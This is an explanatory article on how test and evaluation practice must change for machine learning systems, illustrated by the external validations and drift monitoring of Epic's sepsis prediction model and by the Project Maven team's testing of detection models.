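# How Test and Evaluation Must Change for Machine Learning Systems

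## What a test programme assumes about software, and what machine learning changes

Test and evaluation is the organised work of finding out whether a system does what it should, both before and during its use. Testing means collecting evidence about how the system behaves, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria, such as a maximum stopping distance or a tolerable error rate. Aircraft makers, medical regulators and armed forces all run such programmes, and software has been tested and evaluated this way for decades.

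A growing number of these systems contain a part whose behaviour nobody wrote down. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until they reproduce the patterns in a body of examples, and the result is called a model. Models read medical scans, steer cars, pick out vehicles in aerial video and answer customers' questions. The established methods of testing were developed for programs that people write line by line, and they are less effective when behaviour comes from data.

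*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) sums up the older approach to the software development lifecycle (SDLC) in three premises: the same input in the same state gives the same output, the code is the only source of truth about what the system does, and quality comes from checking that code against a specification, stage by stage.

### A conventional programme, step by step

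Take an emergency brake for a lorry. A sensor measures the gap to whatever is ahead, and a short program decides whether to brake.

The programme starts from requirements, which are written statements of what the system must do. One requirement might be that if the gap is under 20 metres and the speed is above 30 km/h, the system must apply full braking within 0.2 seconds. Testers derive test cases from each requirement, and each test case pairs an input with its expected result. The test oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is right. Here the requirement is the oracle, since anyone can see from it that the system should brake fully at 15 metres and 50 km/h.

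Nobody can try every combination of gap and speed. Testers therefore divide the inputs into partitions, groups that the program should handle alike, and try a few values from each, with extra values near the edges, such as 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 metres. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the program handling 12 metres much as it handles 13. The number of combinations multiplies as inputs are added, but most failures can be found without testing them all. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which interactions among six or fewer inputs were enough to trigger most software failures, so a test set that covers all combinations of up to six inputs catches most of what an exhaustive one would.

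Testers can also measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run, and branch coverage is the equivalent measure for the points where the program chooses between paths. Such measures are used to check that at least one test has exercised each part of the logic (*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, 2019). *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a fault that appears only when the input is one particular eight-digit hexadecimal value. Random testing would practically never hit that value, but a coverage report would show that some lines had never run, and a tester could then examine them.

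When a programmer changes a function, the team repeats earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that what worked before still works. The team can often repeat only a few of them, because it can see from the code which functions call the changed one.

This begins as developmental testing, which takes place during design and construction to find faults and guide the engineers. It moves from single units to combined parts to the whole system. Operational testing comes later and uses ordinary drivers, real roads and bad weather to learn whether the brake is fit for its job. If the results meet the agreed criteria, the customer accepts the system and fields it, or puts it into real use (industry calls this "deployment"). The verdict applies to a particular version in its operating conditions, meaning the range of places, users, inputs and threats in which it has to work. The program stays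 the same until somebody knowingly changes it.

### How a model comes into being

If a camera replaces the distance sensor and the brake must respond to pedestrians, no programmer can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from a few million pixel values. Developers instead collect images, and people label each one.

The developers choose a general form for the model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, or parameters. A common form is the neural network, made up of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes the result on. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model for images may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and the individual values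 generally have no straightforward meaning. The developers also choose an objective function, a numerical score for how well the model is doing. Training repeatedly runs the model on examples, computes the score, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. Because training has no other measure of a good output, a poorly chosen objective function can produce a model that scores well but does the intended task badly.

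The data need splitting before any of this starts:

- **Training data** set the parameters.
- **Validation data** let the developers compare candidate versions and settings during the work. A common scheme cuts the available data into *k* parts, trains on all but one, checks on the part left out, and rotates.
- **Test data**, typically 10 to 30 percent of the whole, stay aside until a model is finished.
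- **An independent test set** goes one step further, because an outside tester holds it and the developers never see it.

Training and test data must be kept separate because a model with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training examples and do badly on other data, a fault known as overfitting. Developers can also overfit a model to the test data. Each time they adjust something in response to a test result, a little information about those data gets into the model, and the next score on them is a little too good.

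Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) of Sandia National Laboratories point out in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that an assessor who receives only the deployed system and its documentation can hardly reconstruct the decisions that shaped the model. They ask for access to the training data, the evaluation data, the learning algorithm and the steps that turned raw data into model inputs. They also identify a mismatch between the training data and the place of use as a key limitation of the technology. This mismatch is called distribution shift, or drift when it builds up over time after fielding. For example, a model that recognises vehicles gets worse as manufacturers bring out new vehicles, even though the model itself has not changed.

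### What happens to each step

**Requirements.** "Brake for pedestrians" is too vague to be a specification. It doesn't say whether to brake for a cyclist pushing a bike, a child half hidden by a bus shelter, or a life-size figure on an advertisement. In effect, the labelled examples serve as the specification, so any gap in the examples is also a gap in the specification. Developers can still write a statistical requirement, for instance that the model must find 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres on an agreed set of images. Alenezi formalises this as an evaluation dataset, a list of measures, and a threshold for each measure. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold, and testers estimate from a finite sample whether it does. This kind of requirement is workable, but most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the dataset.

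The oracle for the labelled images is the person who labelled them. For nearly everything else the camera will see, nobody has established the right answer. This is the oracle problem. Paying for more labels only partly solves this, and in some fields even experts struggle to provide them. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional will have trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. Systems that write text pose a different problem, since many answers may be acceptable. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, contrast this with an online checkout, where the shop has either recorded the order or not.

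Testers have two partial substitutes, both borrowed from ordinary software. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should, without checking whether any single output is right. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should not change the steering decision. In differential testing, testers give the same input to several independently built systems and investigate where they disagree. Pei and colleagues built a differential testing tool and ran it on 15 models trained on five datasets. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving model correctly steered left in one image but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy. Both methods are good at finding faults but poor at certifying that a system works. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe, a model can satisfy every relation the testers thought of and still be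 faulty, and differential testing misses any error that all the systems share. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors.

**Partitions.** The lorry's original program changed its behaviour only at 20 metres, but testers can't assume that a learned model's behaviour changes only at known points. The Department of Defense compares such models with aircraft, whose performance changes smoothly almost everywhere, with an exception near the speed of sound that physics predicts. For most learned models, no theory predicts where the exceptions lie. Regions of bad performance may be scattered through the whole range of inputs, so passes at two neighbouring test points are weak evidence that the model would pass at a point between them. The guidebook recommends measuring average performance with a planned sample and worst-case performance with a separate search for failures, in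 which each result guides the next test.

Code coverage, a conventional measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, is nearly meaningless for neural networks. A network's code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every input, while its learned behaviour is stored in the parameters. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

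They proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test, as a replacement. The analogy with code coverage is appealing and further criteria followed, but the evidence for them is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites for eight models and checked whether suites with higher coverage exposed more defects. They defined defects as inputs with small deliberate alterations that made the model go wrong. Of 64 results, 2 showed a strong positive relation and 33 a negative one. Coverage is also sensitive to the threshold. In their toy network of six neurons, it falls from 67% at a threshold of 0 to 17% at 0.75.

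Coverage remains a poor guide to errors, even with newer criteria and newer models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria mostly register novelty. They were better at measuring the diversity of a test suite, which they tracked in most of the 33 configurations examined. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* reports a more basic flaw in one of the leading criteria. It violates monotonicity, meaning that adding a test can lower coverage, and its value can depend on the order of the tests.

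A more sophisticated coverage measure might not help, because neurons respond to features that the model learned in training. High coverage shows that the tests contain those features, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that this may only mean the test set has the same biases as the training set. If the training images contained no wheelchairs, the model may have no neuron that responds to them, so neuron coverage would not reveal that the tests lack them too.

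**Regression tests.** Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Two runs with the same code and the same data can therefore end in two different models, which may have equal scores and fail on different images. So "the same software, trained again" is a new object. Retraining on extra data, say to fix a weakness with night-time images, can shift any of the parameters, and no list of function calls shows which daytime behaviour to recheck. (Random variation in use is a separate matter. A finished image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture. A language model often picks its words partly by chance, and may answer the same question differently twice.)

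**Acceptance.** Since behaviour depends on data as well as code, a version number for the code no longer identifies what the customer accepted. Alenezi lists what a team has to record to reproduce a given behaviour: the code, the data snapshot, the definitions that turn raw data into inputs, the parameters, any standing instructions to a language model, and the computing environment. Some of these may be outside the team's control. If a company rents a language model from a cloud provider, for example, an update to the model can change how the company's product behaves. Even if every item stays fixed, conditions in the world can change enough that a system no longer meets the thresholds it met at acceptance.

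### The arithmetic of a clean test run

Because partitions and coverage are less informative for machine learning systems, much of the testing has to rely on sampling, in which testers draw situations from real use, run the system on them and count the failures. They can then use simple arithmetic to work out how strong a claim the count supports.

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 299 passes in 299 tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 passes and no failures can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. For any *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on *p* at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation has been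 used in medicine for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume it carried no risk.

Showing a lower failure rate takes more tests. For 95% confidence, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 29 trials without a failure to support a rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. One in a million would take about three million. Any failure raises the number further, so supporting a rate below 1% with one failure on record requires 473 tests in all.

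"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or worse, a run of 299 tests would finish without a failure at most one time in twenty. This guarantee no longer holds when a team tests several versions and selects one that passed. If a team trains twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives each its own fresh run of 299 tests, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version will finish without a failure.

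Comparisons between small rates need even more data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a chatbot that gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts. This result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. But it is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two. A clean result from a modest number of tests is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare and catastrophic ones, and no practical number of passive tests changes that.

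The formula has two conditions, and test programmes for learned systems easily break both. One is that the tests come from real use, in the proportions of real use. Suppose a tenth of the lorry's driving is at night, and the pedestrian detector fails in 0.1% of daytime situations and 20% of night-time ones. Its overall failure rate is about 2.1%. A tester who draws 299 situations from actual driving has about a 0.2% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who happens to collect all 299 by day has a 74% chance of seeing none, and will then report a failure rate "below 1%" for a system with more than twice that rate. The results would not reveal the mistake, and more daytime tests would only make the false claim more precise.

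The other condition is that the tests are independent. If frames from the same stretch of video tend to pass or fail together, 300 frames from 30 stretches count as fewer than 300 tests. In the extreme case, where they always do, the frames count as 30 tests and support a bound of about 10%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

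Testers cannot simply credit a retrained model with its predecessor's 299 passes, because the new parameters may fail where the old ones succeeded. Running the same tests again gives fresh evidence, provided the developers have learned nothing from them in the meantime. If the developers used earlier failures to choose new training data, the tests have influenced the training, and passing them no longer indicates how the model will perform on untested inputs.

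Discarding the old record entirely also seems wasteful, particularly when the change was small. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a conservative method for giving partial credit to an earlier system's history. They observe that engineers have long made such arguments for mechanical equipment and that software brings some challenges. Srivastava proposes listing what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. That looks feasible for a tool or a permission check around the model, but it is hard to see what a short list of dependencies would contain for the parameters themselves. Srivastava has not tried the scheme on real programmes.

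### Is this only a difference of degree?

Most of these problems, taken individually, are not new. Ordinary programs also meet conditions their programmers did not foresee, and programs that do several things at once can give different results depending on timing. Testers used differential testing on conventional software without written specifications long before Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found little correlation between code coverage and defect detection in ordinary programs, and present their own result as a parallel. Statistical targets are old as well. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* records that the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the formula above, showing this by testing alone would take 2,995 demands without a failure.

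Whether a system needs new test methods depends on whether people wrote down its behaviour, not on whether it is called AI or how difficult its task is. Expert systems, theorem provers and conventional grammar checkers all count as AI, but people wrote their rules by hand. The Department of Defense therefore treats them as "just software", to which standard test methods apply.

When someone has written the rules a program follows, a tester who runs out of tests can still read the code. An engineer can trace a branch to the requirement it serves, find the condition that no test has reached, and work out what a change to one routine can affect. The conventional steps also support each other, so a missing oracle for the whole system matters less if each unit has a clear specification. All of these fallbacks depend on written rules, which training does not produce, so they weaken together. The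 objection can therefore be right about each step and still be misleading about the programme as a whole.

The boundary between conventional software and machine learning is not sharp. A person can read a trained decision tree with a dozen branches in a minute, while some conventional systems are so large that nobody reads them in full. Smith and colleagues conclude that proper testing will sometimes favour a simpler model that still meets the mission's needs, because testers can assess it more easily.

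## A hospital sepsis alarm that failed outside its development data

Hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, ran into several of these problems at once. Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early antibiotics save lives, but sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses in the first hours. Older alarms applied fixed rules to measurements such as temperature and pulse, and they went off constantly. A director at Saint Louis University Hospital said that "pretty much everybody" who came in triggered the old alarm (Aquino, 2019).

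Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. These customers could switch on the sepsis model within that software, and hundreds of hospitals did.

### How Epic built the model

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released it in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ). The model is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. The program multiplies each item it takes from a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It repeats this every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

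The trouble came largely from the labels, not from an unreadable model, since customers could look up the full formula. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the medical informatics researcher Karandeep Singh explains that the model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors had already noticed, at the time they noticed them, even though doctors miss some cases. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting treatment that had already begun.

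Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts its staff will receive.

### The Michigan validation

Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had licensed the model although no one had independently checked its performance. He, Andrew Wong and colleagues then validated the model externally, testing it on patients from an institution that contributed nothing to its development. This is a harder test than one on held-back development data, because the patients, the doctors' habits and the record-keeping can all differ.

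The team published its study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It identified sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%) met. The alarm's AUC was 0.63.

With the threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, 843 of which involved sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert on each patient. If they reassessed a patient at every high score to find sepsis developing within the next four hours,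 they would have needed 109 assessments per case. Nearly one patient in five triggered an alert, and staff who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the conclusions. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that should precede real use and had picked a low threshold, better suited to a rapid-response team than to ward doctors and nurses. Epic added in its statement to TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*) that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

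The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The 183 flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics are a better argument for the model, since an alarm is mainly useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. But about 40% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, or about 680, also went without timely antibiotics. The model thus flagged roughly a fifth of the patients who most needed an alarm, and those patients made up about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

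Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study compared deaths before and after the alerts went live, so other changes in care could explain some of the difference.

Singh thought the gap came from the two sides' different definitions of sepsis and its onset, not from a miscalculation by Epic. The choice of hospital also matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports Michigan's result, with a pooled AUC of 0.65 from evaluations covering 922,754 cases.

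### Was the alarm ahead of the doctors?

An alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered antibiotics for sepsis is accurate but of little use. The 2021 validation used scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act earlier than that. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and found that in 85% of sepsis cases some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign of treatment. They then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

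| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of hospitalisations, so before treatment began, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as anyone else in the study. The researchers attribute this to label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record and may raise the score. Some of the fall in AUC may also have occurred because patients had far fewer orders on file at the earlier cut-off, so the model had less data. Epic responded in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other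 organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published on its benefits for patients.

An ordinary test on held-out data would have missed this fault. Held-out records contain the same kind of doctors' orders as the training records, so the leak raises the test score too. To find the leak, a tester had to ask when each piece of information became available.

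### The retrained version

Epic started on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in 2022. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing labels with Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. It also began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls a major shift.

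The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it locally. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran unseen in the background. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

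Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its cases. The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so an alarm that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total.

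A high AUC may also depend heavily on patients who are easy to classify. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for a locally trained version 2, tested on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Using other standard definitions of sepsis with the same model and patients changed the overall AUC to 0.85 or 0.94.

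Results differ even more depending on whether a study counts patients or predictions. Most studies measure whether the model flagged a patient at some point before sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score. At the Tufts hospitals around Boston, which ran version 2 without local training, the AUC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one by the second method. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on the chosen time window, and Tuttle and colleagues consider neither method sufficient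 alone.

These accuracy figures do not show whether the alerts save lives, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure. They report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

### When the patients change

Even a model that passes local validation can get worse afterwards. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) mentions a STAT analysis in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time. The pandemic brought a much faster change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the fourth week of the outbreak. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the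 share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

Two different changes could produce such a surge. One is a change in the inputs. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, even if a patient with given vital signs and test results was still as likely to have sepsis as before. The other is a change in the link between inputs and outcome, often called concept drift. COVID-19 can itself cause fever and fast breathing, so the same readings may have become weaker evidence of the bacterial sepsis that hospitals' procedures were built around. If *x* is the patient's record and *y* is whether sepsis develops, a change in inputs alters P(*x*), the frequency of each kind of record, and concept drift alters P(*y* | *x*), the probability of sepsis given the record.

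A hospital can detect a change in inputs the same day, without knowing who turned out to have sepsis, but it needs outcomes to detect concept drift. The 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy, so its results can't show how much of each occurred.

However, changed inputs can do harm by themselves. If sepsis became half as common at Michigan while the original model's sensitivity and its false alarm rate among patients without sepsis stayed the same, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis would fall from 12% to 6%.

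### How drift monitoring works

A monitoring team can track inputs such as patients' average temperature, the mix of wards and the share of patients whose blood tests are missing. It can also track outputs, including the distribution of scores and the share of patients who trigger an alert. Counting alerts alone would have understated the change during the outbreak. In its third week, the 24 hospitals had only 13% more alerts per day than in the eight weeks before the first case, because they had fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert had risen by two thirds.

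Next the team sets a baseline from a period when it has reason to believe the model worked, long enough to include ordinary ups and downs. Over those eight weeks, the weekly alert share stayed between about 8.5% and 9.6%. The team then decides how large a difference from the baseline will set off an alarm, and checks each new week against that limit. With a limit of one and a half times the baseline, the alarm would have gone off in the third week of the outbreak, when the share reached 15%, but not in the second, when it was 11%. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so this check would have caught the problem at most a few days before the nurses did.

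When a monitoring alarm goes off, the team has to find the cause, which might be a broken data feed, a laboratory that has switched units, a new kind of patient or a change in doctors' habits. The team then has to check the model's accuracy on recent cases before deciding whether to pause the sepsis alerts, move the threshold or retrain the model. Retraining may need a regulator's approval if the model counts as a medical device.

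Many teams reduce the comparison to one number. A common choice is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bands and compares the share of patients in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50% used to have low scores, 30% medium and 20% high. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.022, to the population stability index (PSI). The medium band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.041. The PSI is therefore about 0.06. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, so this shift would not trigger a warning. Yet the high band has grown by half, and if high scores trigger alerts, staff now have 300 patients to assess instead of 200.

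The pandemic figures give a similar result. With only two bands, patients with an alert and patients without, the PSI is about 0.03 when the alert share rises from 9% to 15%. It is about 0.12 when the share rises from 9% to 21%, so the index barely passes its alarm level even though the share has more than doubled. Finer bands can raise the index, but they also make it noisier. With ten equal bands and 100 patients a week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. The customary levels don't depend on sample size or on how much a shift burdens staff, so a hospital is better off setting its own limit on a quantity it cares about, such as alerts per nurse.

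Statistics of this kind cannot detect concept drift when the distribution of scores stays the same. If the same proportion of patients score above 6 as last year, the PSI is zero, even if half as many of those patients now have sepsis.

### Outcomes that come late or already altered

Outcomes should fill that gap, but they arrive slowly and in a misleading order. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median stay was 86 hours for patients without sepsis and 268 hours for patients with it. A team that relies on discharge records will therefore see mostly patients without sepsis at first and learn about missed cases more than a week later.

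Treatment then distorts the record of who had sepsis. To count as a Sepsis-3 case in the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient needed a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose the model gives a low score to a patient with sepsis and the doctors miss it too. The patient never gets the antibiotics and is recorded as not having sepsis, so the worst kind of error counts as a correct prediction and improves the model's results.

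Alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy, because a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their study, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change significantly after the new model went live. Conversely, prompt treatment may prevent organ damage and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

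Even the recorded time of onset is doubtful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset. If the survey's gap held there, a typical correct alert would have come about five hours after the surveyed clinicians would have started antibiotics.

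Running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, keeps its alerts from altering outcomes. Dutta and colleagues did this for over five months, calculated the AUC every week and found no drift. The four health systems in the other 2026 study couldn't do the same because they already depended on the alarm for patient care. Silent running still doesn't reveal untreated cases. To find them, physicians have to read a random sample of charts that includes patients with low scores and no treatment, which is slow and expensive when only a few patients in a hundred have sepsis.

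## Project Maven and the recognition of targets in unfamiliar conditions

The sepsis model lost accuracy when it moved from one hospital to another. Models that identify military targets face larger changes, such as from desert to jungle or from summer to snow, often at short notice and with few images of the new conditions to test on. The best-known case is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to help analysts review the enormous volume of video from its drones.

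*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Maven as a project that automatically detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video to help commands locate them in near real time. A detection model draws a box around each object it finds in a frame and attaches a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Tracking software then follows the box from frame to frame.

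The name Maven now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows the detections on one screen with radar, satellite and text data. It has more recently gained language models. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the platform over at least ten rounds of exercises from late 2020, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel now use it. The published accuracy figures concern the detection models, which are only one component of the system.

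### How the Maven team tested a model

The fullest public account is a case study in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). It is sympathetic, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a member of the committee that wrote it, had run Maven.

The Project Maven team bought detection algorithms from commercial vendors and trained them on military data. Its first staff had no experience testing AI, and the department had no manual for it. They borrowed methods from industry and universities and relied heavily on outside help, including from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Vendors supplied their own test results, but the team also tested every model on images it had withheld from the vendors.

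A detector's score should reflect both the objects it misses and its false detections. Suppose the test images contain 100 vehicles and the model draws 80 boxes, 60 of them correct. Its recall, the share of vehicles it finds, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 75%. In the sepsis studies, these measures were called sensitivity and positive predictive value. The F-score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

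Testers decide whether a model's box is correct by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the human labeller's box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one sits 2 pixels to the side of the other, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their intersection over union is 0.67. With a 4-pixel offset, it is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. Testers often require at least 0.5, so the box that is off by 2 pixels would count as a find, and the box that is off by 4 would count as both a false alarm and a missed vehicle. Lowering the requirement raises the score without any change to the model, so intersection over union is, as the National Academies put it, more of a parameter than a metric. The team also used mean average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the types of object.

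After the tests on withheld images, models went through tests in an integration laboratory and on live flights. The department had set no formal requirements for model performance, so acceptance depended mainly on whether the Maven team and the users agreed that a model had done well enough in operational conditions. This gave the users a real say in the decision, but it meant there was no fixed standard for rejecting a model.

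The team also tested each update, taking longer when more had changed. Later updates usually needed less testing than the first few. One developer's tools cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. However, the National Academies note that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation and don't yet cover the system around it.

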